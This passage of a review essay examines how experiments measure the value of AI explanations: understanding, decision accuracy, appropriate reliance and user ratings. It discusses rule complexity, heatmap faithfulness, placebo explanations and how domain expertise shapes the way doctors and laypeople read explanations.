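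The researchers also did not vary the time available. Participants in experiment 1 had up to an hour and received a fixed payment, so they had some reason to hurry and no financial reason to be accurate. If people miss the bathrooms because their attention is limited, a deadline might make the effect larger, but it might also make people ignore the formula completely.

The model and the task were narrow too. Participants estimated a number with the help of a linear formula. They did not classify anything, and none of them saw a decision tree, a rule list or a post-hoc explanation. The researchers argue that the black-box conditions are also informative about complex models, since participants could not know that the box contained a linear formula. This is a fair argument about how people react to a closed box. But a deep neural network has no short list of coefficients to reveal, so the clear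 conditions have no obvious equivalent for such a model.

Details of the two formulas may have affected the results. The eight-feature formula had a negative coefficient for total rooms, which corrects for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms but looks like a mistake. People with the two-feature formula knew six things about each apartment that the model did not use. Decision researchers call this the broken-leg problem, after a model that accurately predicts how often people go to the cinema but does not account for one of them having just broken a leg. Participants might have trusted the short formula more if someone had told them that the other six features would barely improve its accuracy.

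The evidence on catching errors comes from three hand-picked apartments, all with too many bathrooms and all overpriced by the model, so it shows only whether people catch one particular error. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) uses a broader sample, which can show whether people catch a model's errors in general. It includes 180 cases that resemble the model's training data and 180 that do not for each of two tasks, predicting reoffending and identifying professions from biographies. The model's accuracy was about 10% lower on the unfamiliar cases in one task and 7% lower in the other.

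### Replications and later evidence

Experiment 2 closely replicated experiment 1, and experiment 4 found the effect on error correction again with new participants. One research group ran all of these experiments, using one dataset. The data and code are public, but nobody else seems to have replicated the experiments directly.

Other studies have used similar material for different questions. *(De)Noise* (2024), with 643 participants, used the same kind of task and a dataset from these experiments to study how to make people's price estimates more consistent. *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020) had 190 people with differing levels of expertise predict apartment rents. This is closer to the missing comparison between experts and laypeople, but the study varied how the model's uncertainty was expressed, not whether people could see inside the model.

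Studies of other explanations partly support the worry that explanations make people accept errors. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants predicted incomes and classified biographies. Feature-based explanations increased reliance on the AI whether it was right or wrong, while example-based explanations helped people stay accurate when it was wrong. An exploratory analysis in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar pattern with explanations from language models. People relied on the AI more when it gave explanations, but much of the increase came in cases where it was wrong, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

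Explanations can also help people rely less on an AI's wrong answers. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022), people solved mazes with an AI that gave a wrong answer on six of thirty test questions. In the explanation condition, the AI also highlighted its path through the maze. The highlighted path reduced overreliance on hard mazes but made no difference on easy and medium ones. The result probably differs from the apartment experiments because people can check a highlighted path by following it. A coefficient of $350,000 per bathroom shows how the model reached its price, but a person still has to know what a third bathroom is worth to judge whether the price is right.

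Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues use their results to make three suggestions for designers: warn people about unusual cases, ask for their own estimate before showing them the model, and hide the model's internals until they ask to see them. Experiment 4 supports the warning, but under ideal conditions, because the message appeared on both unusual apartments and never on an ordinary one. A real system would need a second model to detect unusual cases. That model would miss some of them and flag some ordinary cases, and these errors might teach people to ignore the warnings.

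Nobody seems to have tested the suggestion about hidden internals on this task. If overload is the cause, hiding the formula should help most people, because it keeps the screen clear while they look at the apartment. If people instead accept the price because they can follow the arithmetic, those who open the formula will be as easily misled as before. People who choose to look inside a model may also differ from those who don't, so a test could randomly assign participants to a visible formula, a hidden one or one they can open, and then compare the whole groups, including people who never open it.

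## Understanding, reliance and preference as separate measures

In the apartment experiments, seeing a two-feature formula made people much better at predicting the model's outputs but often worse at correcting its largest error. Whether the formula was a good explanation therefore depends on what an explanation is for. Researchers use four main criteria. The first is whether the explanation helps users understand the model, which researchers usually test by asking them to predict its outputs. The second is whether it helps users make better decisions. The third is whether it leads them to rely on the model appropriately, following its good advice and rejecting its bad advice. The fourth is whether they rate the explanation highly, by calling it clear or satisfying or by choosing it over another.

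### One explanation, several scores

Suppose two groups of loan officers review the same 100 applications. Both groups see a model's advice to approve or refuse, and one group also sees the model's formula. The model is right about 80 of the applicants and wrong about 20. The table gives invented results for an average officer in each group.

| Measure | Advice only | Advice and formula |
|---|---|---|
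| Model outputs predicted correctly, out of 100 | 70 | 95 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 70 | 78 |
| Right advice followed, out of 80 | 60 | 76 |
| Wrong advice followed, out of 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Satisfaction with the system, out of 7 | 4.1 | 5.8 |

The formula improves the officers' understanding, decisions and satisfaction, but they now accept nearly all of the model's mistakes. Their decisions improve only because the model is usually right. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the model is right, *r* the share of its right advice that people follow, and *w* the share of its wrong advice that they follow. With only two possible decisions, rejecting wrong advice leads to the right one, so

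share of correct decisions = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*)

With the formula, officers make 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 78% of their decisions correctly. If the model were right only 60% of the time and the officers behaved the same way, those with the formula would make 61% of their decisions correctly and those without it 65%. The two groups do equally well when the model is right two-thirds of the time. An experimenter who uses an accurate model can therefore report that an explanation improves decisions when it mostly makes people agree with the model more often.

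Satisfaction can differ even more from the other measures. An applicant might give the highest rating for clarity to a polite letter that wrongly lists her credit history as the reason for her rejection.

### What makes rules hard to follow

Even when the aim is only to understand a model, some kinds of complexity make this harder than others. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, measured these differences for decision sets, which are lists of independent if-then rules. Their rules described the food preferences of imaginary aliens. A typical rule might be that if an alien is calm, or is nodding on a sunny day, it wants either spices or vegetables with grains. Participants had no prior knowledge of these preferences, so they had to get their answers from the rules. A parallel clinical version replaced moods and meals with symptoms and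 drugs to make the decision feel more serious.

Participants did three tasks. In the simulation task, they read the rules and some facts about an alien and chose a meal that would satisfy it. In the verification task, they saw a proposed meal and said whether it would satisfy the alien. In the counterfactual task, they said whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien were different, such as "anxious" instead of "hoarse" in the clinical version.

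Lage and colleagues varied one kind of complexity in each experiment. They changed the size of the decision set (two, five or ten lines, with two or five terms in each rule's output), the number of cognitive chunks (one, three or five), or the number of times the relevant facts appeared in the rules (two to five). A chunk is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules. In the loan case, it might be "a balance above $10,000 or no existing loans". The researchers either named each chunk and defined it separately, or wrote out the combination in full wherever it was needed.

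They ran each experiment in both domains, making six runs in total, and recruited 150 people for each run. They analysed only 367 of the 900 participants, excluding nearly all the others for failing practice questions. The results therefore apply to people who already handle logical rules fairly well. They asked participants to put accuracy first and speed second. The table shows how much each increase in complexity added to response times on correctly answered questions, and to difficulty ratings on a five-point scale.

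| One more... | Seconds, clinical | Seconds, recipe | Difficulty, clinical | Difficulty, recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line in the decision set | 1.2 | 1.0* | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Term in each rule's output | 2.4 | 1.6* | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Cognitive chunk | 6.0 | 5.9 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Repetition of the relevant facts | 1.9* | 0.9* | 0.06* | 0.07* |

An asterisk marks an effect that is not significant after correction for the number of tests. (The paper's text says that lines and terms slowed people significantly only in the recipe domain, but its p-values show this for the clinical one.)

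Going from one chunk to five added about 24 seconds to response times, while going from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds. Neither change significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because people who had been told to put accuracy first took longer instead of making more mistakes. Measuring only accuracy would not have revealed the effect of complexity.

The choice of task did affect accuracy. In the clinical experiment on size, the odds of a correct answer were about a quarter as high for counterfactual questions as for simulation questions, and people took 21 seconds longer to answer them. But chunks added the most time in all three tasks, so Lage and colleagues suggest that researchers could use the quicker simulation task to find which kinds of complexity matter.

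#### Why chunks cost more than repetition

A repeated fact gives the reader more places to look, but Lage and colleagues printed the input conditions in blue, so someone looking for "sunny" could scan the blue words and skip the rest. A chunk takes more work because the reader has to find out whether the combination is true of this alien, remember the answer, and use it in another rule. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, a longer report on the same experiments, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) explain that they made every chunk necessary for the correct answer so that people could not skip to the relevant one.

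Length explains little of the difference, because each named chunk added one line for its definition, and each extra line added only about a second in the experiment on size. This account of the extra work fits the design, but the experiments did not test it directly.

The small slowdown from repetition is also less certain than the large slowdown from chunks. A rough calculation from the published p-values gives an upper limit of about five seconds per repetition in the clinical domain and three in the recipe domain. The researchers recruited different people for each experiment, one experiment after another, so the ranking could partly reflect differences between the groups. This is less likely because the ranking was the same in both domains.

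Naming the chunks, rather than writing the combinations out in full, added about 13 seconds in the clinical domain and eight in the recipe domain. The researchers had expected names to save time, based on a well-known idea in psychology that the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. That grouping helps because the reader already knows the three agencies. The alien chunks were new to everyone, and each name appeared only twice in the rules, so readers had to learn a definition they would barely use. Lage and colleagues propose testing whether the result changes when people already know the concept or use it more often. A credit analyst who has used "debt-to-income ratio" for years may well benefit from the name.

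Developers of decision sets have often tried to reduce the overlap between rules, which mainly reduces repetition. On this evidence, they would do better to limit length and avoid introducing new concepts.

#### Different data, different proxies

It would be convenient to have one formal measure of simplicity for every model. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, did not choose one in advance. They trained 500 decision trees on each of two datasets, one about whether mushrooms are poisonous and the other about whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, and kept those that were accurate enough. They then looked for the tree whose outputs people could predict most quickly. The score of a tree *M* was

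score(*M*) = average over sampled inputs *x* of [*T* − *t*(*x*, *M*)]

where *t*(*x*, *M*) is the average time people took to work out the tree's output for input *x*, and *T* is a cap on response time. Anything slower than the cap scored zero. Testing every tree on people would have taken far too long, so after each test, a statistical model used the similarities between trees to pick a promising one to test next. A group of machine-learning researchers served as the participants for ten rounds on each dataset.

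Response times fell on both datasets, but the trees that people handled quickly were simple in different ways. The search ended with the trees that had the fewest nodes and shortest paths on the mushroom data, and with the tree that used the fewest features on the income data. The algorithm had no information about any of these properties. In separate simulations, the best tree by one proxy could rank very low by another, so a developer who chose the wrong proxy might discard the most usable model.

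This suggests that the best proxy depends on the data, but the evidence comes from one small group and one search per dataset, and another search might have produced a different result. An earlier attempt with crowdworkers failed because their response times varied too much.

Both studies also measured only how well people could carry out a model's rules. People can do this perfectly without asking whether the rules make sense, as participants in the apartment experiments did when they calculated a price of $1.5 million for a one-bedroom apartment.

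### How faithful an explanation has to be

Participants in these studies saw the model's actual rules. Post-hoc explanations usually only approximate the model, and developers compare them by faithfulness scores, assuming that a more faithful explanation produces better understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 200 people.

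Participants saw a series of wavy curves and predicted whether an AI would label each one A or B. The label depended on a short stretch of the curve, which contained a peak for A and a valley for B. The rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could not find the important one by eye. A heatmap highlighted the part of the curve the AI had supposedly used. For one group, the highlighted area matched the important stretch exactly. For the other groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that the overlap was only 85%, 70% or 55%. There was no real AI, which let the researchers set the heatmap's faithfulness exactly. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted 20 more without it.

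| Overlap with the important stretch | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 points |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 points |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 points |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 points |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People did clearly worse with heatmaps at 70% and 55% faithfulness than with a perfect heatmap, but there was no meaningful difference between 70% and 55%. Improving faithfulness over that range would therefore raise the reported faithfulness score without meaningfully helping these users. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, since the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about two. This matters because Baer and colleagues consider differences of that size plausible between real explanation methods.

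The averages don't show how much people within a group differed. With a perfect heatmap, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the labels correctly, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% faithfulness, nobody scored above 75%. Lower faithfulness therefore reduced the number of people who worked out how to use the heatmap, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

The 23 high scorers did not all understand the AI in the same sense. Twelve correctly said that it used peaks and troughs, nine described something else and two reported no pattern. Some may have known what to do without being able to put it into words, which is common with unfamiliar shapes. A researcher who asked them to describe the model would have counted about half of them as not understanding it, even though they all succeeded when asked for predictions.

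Every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment cannot show whether the worst heatmaps were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place. The threshold may also be specific to this kind of error, where the heatmap is slightly out of place. A heatmap that covers the right stretch but adds scattered noise elsewhere might have a different effect.

### Confident misreadings

People can read too much into a perfectly faithful explanation, as the refused applicant did with her counterfactual. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They showed 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, four kinds of explanation of models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. These were a bar chart of each input's overall importance to the model, a map of how one person's prediction would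 change as two inputs varied, a counterfactual, and the model itself, shown as either a tree or an equation.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation answered one statement but not the other, though both sounded relevant. For example, people who saw the bar chart judged whether a higher body-mass index and insulin level would increase the predicted risk. The chart showed that these inputs mattered but not whether they raised or lowered the risk, so the correct answer was "cannot infer".

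Participants judged the answerable statement correctly 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. They were much worse at recognising what an explanation had left out, doing so 39% of the time with the counterfactual and significantly less often with each of the other three. They also rated the map and the bar chart more favourably for being easy to understand and sufficiently detailed. A designer who relied on those ratings would have chosen the two explanations that people understood best, but whose omissions they missed more often than the counterfactual's.

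The data only partly support Xuan and colleagues' conclusion that easily understood explanations are especially prone to misreading. People also over-read the raw model, even though it was as hard to understand as the counterfactual, and the study found no significant difference between the raw model and either of the easy explanations on the unanswerable questions. There was also only one such question for each type of explanation, and some may have been more tempting to answer than others.

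Confidence was a poor guide to these errors. People who were right about answerable statements were more confident than those who were wrong, but on unanswerable statements, people who wrongly gave a definite answer were more confident than those who correctly said they could not tell. The latter difference was significant for the bar chart and the raw model. The answer options may partly explain this, because someone who is lost may also choose "cannot infer" and be scored as having recognised the explanation's limits. This would make the correct answers look less confident, and the scores would overstate how many people recognised those limits.

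### Better decisions than a placebo

The second criterion is whether people decide better with an explanation. Comparing their decisions with pure guessing can be misleading, so Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) included a placebo in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*. Their 796 participants compared two models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings and chose the one they thought would be more accurate in the real world. One model had learned from listings in New York and the other from listings in Los Angeles. Since the researchers tested both on New York listings, the New York model was the right choice.

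Each person saw bar charts of feature importance for ten listings. Some charts showed SHAP attributions, and others showed the coefficients of ridge or lasso regression, two kinds of simple linear model. The placebo charts looked the same but showed random importance values. The researchers also used two versions of the data, a dense one with 19 numerical features and a sparse one with eight more.

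| Correct choices | SHAP | Lasso | Ridge | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse data | 69.5% | 54.3% | 46.7% | 60.2% |
| Dense data | 52.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 61.6% | 54.2% | 50.9% | 54.8% |

On sparse data, people given SHAP explanations were right 69.5% of the time, and people given random numbers were right 60.2% of the time. Chance was 50%, so about half of SHAP's apparent benefit had nothing to do with the content of the explanation. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants ignored the charts and picked the model with the smaller displayed error, although the instructions told them not to. This rule would have been right for six of the ten listings in the sparse version and five of the ten in the dense version, which fits the random-number results well. The researchers did not test this guess.

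On sparse data, people shown ridge coefficients did worse than people shown random numbers. This counts against the idea that simple models always lead to better judgements. It does not quite show that an explanation can be worse than none, because every group had a chart. The ridge and SHAP charts also explained different models, so the gap between them may not be entirely due to the explanations.

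Which listing people saw affected their answers more than almost anything else in the experiment, including most of the differences between explanation methods. A study that uses only a few cases can therefore favour one explanation over another by accident. Dinu and colleagues also found no sign that showing fewer features helped people pick the better model, although the apartment experiments had found that fewer features made a model easier to simulate. These results suggest that an explanation can help people predict what a model will do without helping them judge whether the model is any good.

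### Advice that replaces a right answer with a wrong one

An increase in correct decisions may hide new mistakes. In the invented loan case, officers with the formula followed 18 pieces of wrong advice, but some officers might have made the same mistakes without it. To measure the harm the advice caused, an experimenter has to know what people thought before they saw it. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) uses this initial judgement to classify each decision.

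| First judgement | AI's advice | Final decision | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Positive consultation |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Negative consultation |
| Any other combination | | | No consultation |

A negative consultation occurs when, for example, a loan officer wants to approve a reliable borrower but changes her mind because of the model's mistaken advice to refuse. If she had wanted to refuse from the start, her final decision would be just as wrong, but the model would not have caused the mistake.

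Two hundred people classified prices with the help of an AI, and in a randomly assigned half of the design they also saw explanations of how each input had contributed to the advice. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which had opposing effects on negative consultations. Perceived transparency directly reduced them, but it was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a greater tendency to hold the AI responsible for the outcome, both of which were associated with more negative consultations. Whether an explanation does harm on balance depends on which effect is larger, and this could easily differ between a game with a small stake and a job in which an officer must answer for her decisions.

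Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects on positive consultations, so explanations did not seem to make people correspondingly more willing to correct their own mistakes. The evidence about trust and responsibility is weaker than the evidence about explanations, because the researchers varied only whether people saw explanations and measured trust and responsibility afterwards. People who already tended to defer to computers may have scored higher on both measures and changed their answers more often.

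The direct effect and the trust effect could also call for different remedies. A clearer explanation should help people who accept bad advice because they cannot see why it is bad, but it might make matters worse for people who accept it because the presence of an explanation makes the AI seem competent.

### When ratings and performance disagree

Ratings are the easiest of the four measures to collect, but there is reason to doubt that they can replace the others. In the realistic task of the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, most people preferred the AI whose mistakes they corrected less often. People's trust ratings also did not predict their performance. The apartment experiments add only weak support for this doubt. Confidence rose slightly without a matching change in behaviour, but this result did not replicate.

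Baer and colleagues also asked people to rate the heatmaps. Of those who saw a perfect heatmap, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55% overlap, where participants' predictions were barely better than guessing, 40% and 37% respectively still agreed. In the perfect-heatmap group, people who gave higher ratings tended to predict somewhat better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43. In the other groups, the correlations were mostly close to zero.

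Some of this is a statistical effect, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that people lose the ability to judge their own understanding when an explanation is flawed. If everyone guesses on 20 questions, luck alone produces a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. The observed standard deviations were 13.1 points at 70% overlap and 12.5 at 55%. Most of the variation between people in those groups was therefore luck, which no rating could have predicted. The group at 85% is more informative because some of its members did predict well, yet their ratings were still a poor guide to their accuracy. But it had only 51 people, so its correlations could easily be off by 0.25 in either direction.

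A newer experiment separates ratings from performance more clearly. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a six-item questionnaire about how predictable a system feels, with statements such as "The system behaves in a predictable manner." They had 200 people study 20 restaurant reviews that a simple program had labelled positive or negative. The program treated "don't" differently from "do not", among other oddities, and mislabelled half of the examples. Participants predicted its labels for new sentences and then filled in the questionnaire.

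Some people saw which words had influenced each label, either as a heatmap over the text or as a bar chart with the same information. On a questionnaire, people with heatmaps rated the program as more predictable, but the type of display had no significant effect on how well people predicted its output. For two other groups, the researchers added random noise to the program. These groups' predictions were much less accurate, but they rated the program as no less predictable. A team that relied on the questionnaire would have chosen heatmaps for no measurable gain in understanding and would not have noticed that its system had become erratic.

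Each condition had only 25 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect of the display on accuracy. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people missed the noise because their own opinions about whether a review was positive gave them a false sense of understanding the program. In an earlier study with invented shapes, where participants had no such opinions, the questionnaire did distinguish between groups who should have found the system more or less predictable.

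The researchers also report that perceived predictability predicts accuracy, which would make the questionnaire a better substitute for a test. This result comes from a statistical model that adjusts for trust and several other ratings. By itself, perceived predictability had almost no correlation with accuracy (*r* = 0.05, *p* = 0.478). The questionnaire correlates at 0.86 with another rating in the model, so the adjusted result may depend heavily on which ratings the researchers included. In the same model, people who trusted the program more predicted it less accurately.

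Lage and colleagues' 2019 experiments seem to contradict this, because difficulty ratings rose and fell with response times. Perhaps people can tell how hard they have worked but not whether they have understood correctly. In the decision-set experiments, participants rated effort and had the rules in front of them. Lage and colleagues also mention that crowdworkers on a fixed fee earn more per hour when they finish quickly, so they may dislike anything that slows them down.

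Some of the disagreement may come from poor questionnaires. Schuff and colleagues argue that most studies of explanations use ratings that nobody has validated, often a single question written for that study. A researcher cannot check from one question whether the answers reflect trust, understanding or general goodwill, but asking several questions on the same subject at least shows whether the answers agree. Even the widely used Explanation Satisfaction Scale, from which Baer and colleagues adapted their questions, lacks this kind of validation.

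Better questionnaires will not solve the whole problem, however. In Baer and colleagues' study, people's opinions of the heatmaps were consistent but had little to do with how well they could predict the AI. The five ratings correlated with one another at 0.65 to 0.83, but their average correlations with accuracy were no higher than 0.24.

### Why ratings are still worth collecting

User preference matters because people can usually decline to use a system they dislike. In research on computer interfaces that Schuff and colleagues cite, users preferred a slower way of entering data as long as it was no more than 20% slower than the alternative. A designer who looked only at speed would have predicted the wrong choice. Similarly, loan officers may stop opening an explanation that improves their decisions if it makes every application tedious. The bank's customers would then not benefit from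 the improvement measured in the laboratory.

Schuff and colleagues draw another comparison with teaching, where students in classes with active exercises learned more than students in lectures but felt they had learned less, apparently because they mistook the extra effort for a lack of progress. This misperception threatened their motivation, and teachers could address it only because the researchers had measured both actual and perceived learning. People may similarly underestimate how much an explanation helps them if it makes them think harder. A low rating would then be a reason to prepare users for the effort rather than replace the explanation.

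Satisfying the recipient may also be part of an explanation's purpose. The refused applicant has no model to supervise and may have no further decision to make about the loan. If the bank owes her an account that she finds clear and respectful, her opinion is the best evidence of whether she got one. Her opinion is not evidence that the account is true, so the bank has to establish that separately.

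Ratings are more informative when researchers collect them from the same people whose understanding they test. Together, the two measures can help identify users who misunderstand the model but feel sure they understand it, which neither a satisfaction score nor a test of understanding can do alone. These users have no reason to ask a colleague for help, as they might if they knew they had misunderstood.

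## How the user's expertise changes the judgement

Novices can confidently misread an explanation because they may have nothing to check it against, and experts can do the same because they may fill its gaps with their own knowledge. Expertise can therefore help or mislead. Studies of it are hard to compare because "expert" can mean someone who knows the subject, knows machine learning, has used the system for a long time, or considers herself an expert.

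### One heatmap, two readers

Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject of a decision, such as medicine, while AI expertise is knowledge of how machine-learning models work. Suppose a model reports pneumonia on a chest X-ray and a heatmap colours the areas that contributed most to the result. A radiologist who knows no machine learning and an engineer who knows no medicine would bring different kinds of expertise to the same heatmap.

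On one X-ray, the colour lies along the edge of the heart. The radiologist can see that this edge is normal, so she doubts the result. The engineer sees a grey shape somewhere in the chest, which seems a reasonable place to look for a chest disease.

On another X-ray, the colour is on a metal letter that marks the patient's left side. Both readers can see that the letter is not part of the lungs, but they draw different conclusions. The radiologist may think the heatmap is broken, since no doctor would diagnose pneumonia from a letter. The engineer suspects that the heatmap is right and the model is at fault. If one hospital used an unusual letter and supplied most of the pneumonia cases, the model could have learned to recognise the hospital, so she would check the training data.

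Now suppose the colour covers a cloudy patch that the radiologist also identifies as pneumonia. She is likely to conclude that the model reads X-rays as she does. The engineer knows that the heatmap shows where the model responded but not what it responded to, which could be a tube crossing the patch. Here, her medical knowledge makes the radiologist more confident than the heatmap justifies.

Practice with a particular system can teach people things that neither medicine nor engineering covers. After a year of using a model, a doctor or an engineer might know that it raises false alarms for patients with pacemakers. Self-perceived expertise, which is how much people believe they know, may differ from what they do know, and it may determine whether they look at the model's heatmap at all.

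In real workplaces these kinds of expertise overlap. Senior radiologists know more medicine than their juniors, but they are also older, probably more confident, and perhaps less used to AI. Researchers can randomly assign who sees a heatmap but not who has more experience, so when a study finds that seniors and juniors react differently, any of the other differences between them could be the cause.

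### How experts check an explanation

*Painting the Black Box White* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which doctors read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are traces of the heart's electrical activity. One trace came with the advice "atrial fibrillation" and the explanation that it had no P waves (small bumps before the main spike of a heartbeat) and an irregular rhythm of QRS complexes (the main spikes).

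A medical student reading an ECG has to look for the bump before each spike, compare the gaps between the spikes, and remember what the combination means, while a cardiologist sees one familiar pattern. Experts group information into larger chunks, so they have fewer items to handle and more attention left for anything odd. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) trace this idea to research on chess players. They also describe a study by Krupinski and colleagues in which trainee pathologists gradually became more efficient at viewing slides and finding the important details over their residencies. The skill does not transfer far. In work by Searston and Tangen, fingerprint experts beat novices at matching fingerprints but did no better than novices with upside-down faces.

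Experts also know how much a normal case can vary. A student who has seen three textbook examples of atrial fibrillation may not know whether a slightly irregular trace shows the condition or a healthy heart. Three more examples from an AI may not help much, because the student needs to know how to tell atrial fibrillation from normal variation.

A cardiologist can read the trace herself and check the explanation against what she sees. If she can see P waves, she knows the explanation is false, whereas the student may only be able to check that it sounds medical.

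When an explanation doesn't match a cardiologist's medical knowledge, the model may have made a mistake, the explanation may misdescribe a sound prediction, or she may have overlooked something. If she always assumes the model is wrong, she will reject some good advice. A match can also mislead her, because a medically plausible explanation can still be unfaithful to the model.

### Familiar and unfamiliar numerals

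Ford and Keane tested the effect of domain knowledge using handwritten digits. They recruited 96 native English speakers in the US, the UK and Ireland and showed them how a neural network had labelled 42 images. Half were ordinary Arabic numerals and half were numerals from Kannada, a language of southern India that participants were not expected to know. In each half, 12 labels were right and 9 were wrong.

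Every label came with three similar images from the network's training data as an explanation by example. Before each half, participants saw a typical image of every digit with its name, so they could compare the Kannada numerals with it. They rated on five-point scales whether each label was correct and whether the explanation was helpful.

| | Arabic numerals | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels that people recognised as right | Almost 100% | 90% |
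| Wrong labels that people recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Average time on right labels | 11.5 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
| Average time on wrong labels | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |
| Helpfulness of explanations for right labels, out of 5 | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of explanations for wrong labels, out of 5 | 3.49 | 3.71 |

The percentages seem to leave out ratings in the middle of the scale. If so, when people gave a definite answer about a wrong Kannada label, they accepted it more often than they rejected it. They spent no longer on these labels than on wrong Arabic ones, so they did not make up for knowing less by taking more care. Their trust in the system did not differ significantly between the two sets of numerals, although they were much worse at catching its mistakes in Kannada.

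Everyone judged both sets, so differences between people cannot explain the result, but differences between the numerals might. Kannada digits could still be harder for anyone to tell apart, even though Ford and Keane matched the images on a standard measure of visual similarity. Repeating the experiment with people who grew up reading Kannada would help show whether familiarity is the cause. If it is, they should catch many more of the Kannada errors than the English speakers did.

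Ford and Keane also conclude that the explanations did not improve people's ability to find errors in the unfamiliar numerals. Their experiment cannot show this, because nobody judged the labels without an explanation. An earlier study by Kenny, Ford and colleagues included a group that saw no explanations, but it tested only Arabic numerals. Seeing similar examples as explanations made people rate the network's errors as less wrong, although people still recognised the errors. Explanations can therefore make people judge mistakes more leniently even in a subject they have known since childhood.

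A designer can also give users some of the knowledge they lack. In an experiment by Dikmen and Burns that Ford and Keane describe, non-experts chose investments with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. Those who were also told why each factor mattered to the decision made fewer risky investments, sometimes against the AI's advice, and reported less trust in the AI. This is useful evidence about domain knowledge because the experimenters chose who received it. In most other studies, participants already have their knowledge, and those with more of it also differ in other ways that come with a career.

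*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared two prediction tasks. In one, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and in the other, 561 people predicted what kind of forest covers a piece of land. Most people have some ideas about reoffending but few about forest cover. The study tested four common types of explanation against three standards: a good explanation should improve people's understanding of the model, help them recognise when it is uncertain, and lead them to trust it as much as it deserves.

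The explanations had very different effects on the crime and forest tasks, and many met none of the standards on the forest task. This fits the idea that people need some domain knowledge to use an explanation. But Wang and Yin randomised the explanations, not expertise, and predicting crime differs from predicting vegetation in many ways besides how much people know about them. Comparing foresters with laypeople on the forest task would test the idea more directly.

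### Residents and specialists

Cabitza and colleagues compared 25 cardiology residents with 19 cardiology specialists from the University Hospital of Siena. Each participant diagnosed 20 ECGs. For each ECG, a simulated AI suggested a diagnosis, followed by a short written explanation. The suggested diagnosis was right 70% of the time. A cardiologist had written the explanations, and eight of the 20 were wrong or not fully relevant to the case.

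Residents rated the explanations more highly than specialists did (adjusted *p* = 0.012). The effect size implies that the resident gave the higher rating in about three out of four resident-specialist pairs. The two groups began with similar trust in AI for reading ECGs, but only the residents' trust rose significantly, and by the end they trusted it more than the specialists did (adjusted *p* = 0.009).

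Specialists may have been better at noticing bad explanations, but Cabitza and colleagues do not report ratings of right and wrong explanations separately for residents and specialists, so their results cannot confirm this. The group as a whole rated wrong explanations about the same as right ones (adjusted *p* = 0.791). The specialists may instead have been more critical of all the explanations.

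Another reason the researchers offer is that residents may have valued help with ECG features they could not yet interpret alone, while specialists learned nothing new from it. They also suggest that residents may have been more used to AI, in which case the study partly compares people with different AI expertise. When the researchers divided the doctors by how accurate they were before seeing any advice, the difference in ratings was not significant (adjusted *p* = 0.155). With 44 people, this does not rule out an effect of skill, but it is unclear whether skill explains why residents' and specialists' ratings differed.

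The ratings matter because doctors who rated the explanations highly were more likely to change their diagnosis after reading one (Spearman correlation 0.57, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly). The evidence is stronger for helpful changes, from a wrong diagnosis to a right one (0.52, adjusted *p* = 0.025). The correlation with harmful changes was not significant (0.39, adjusted *p* = 0.077), but it is large enough that a bigger study might find a significant one. If residents think better of explanations, they may be more likely to correct a wrong diagnosis after reading one, but also more likely to abandon a right one.

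Other medical studies also suggest that less specialised readers react more strongly. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, report that correct advice helps physicians who are not experts in the task. But correct advice would also help someone who believed everything an AI suggested, so this result does not show that non-specialists can tell when to follow the AI's advice.

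DHInsights, a digital health publication, describes a dermatology study in which a language model explained its diagnoses with plausible reasoning about ambiguous features of the skin. People without clinical knowledge found the explanations convincing. Trained clinicians resisted explanations that conflicted with their own judgement and were more likely to use them to examine their own decisions critically. AI support made the clinicians more accurate overall, but the written explanations were not an especially helpful form of support.

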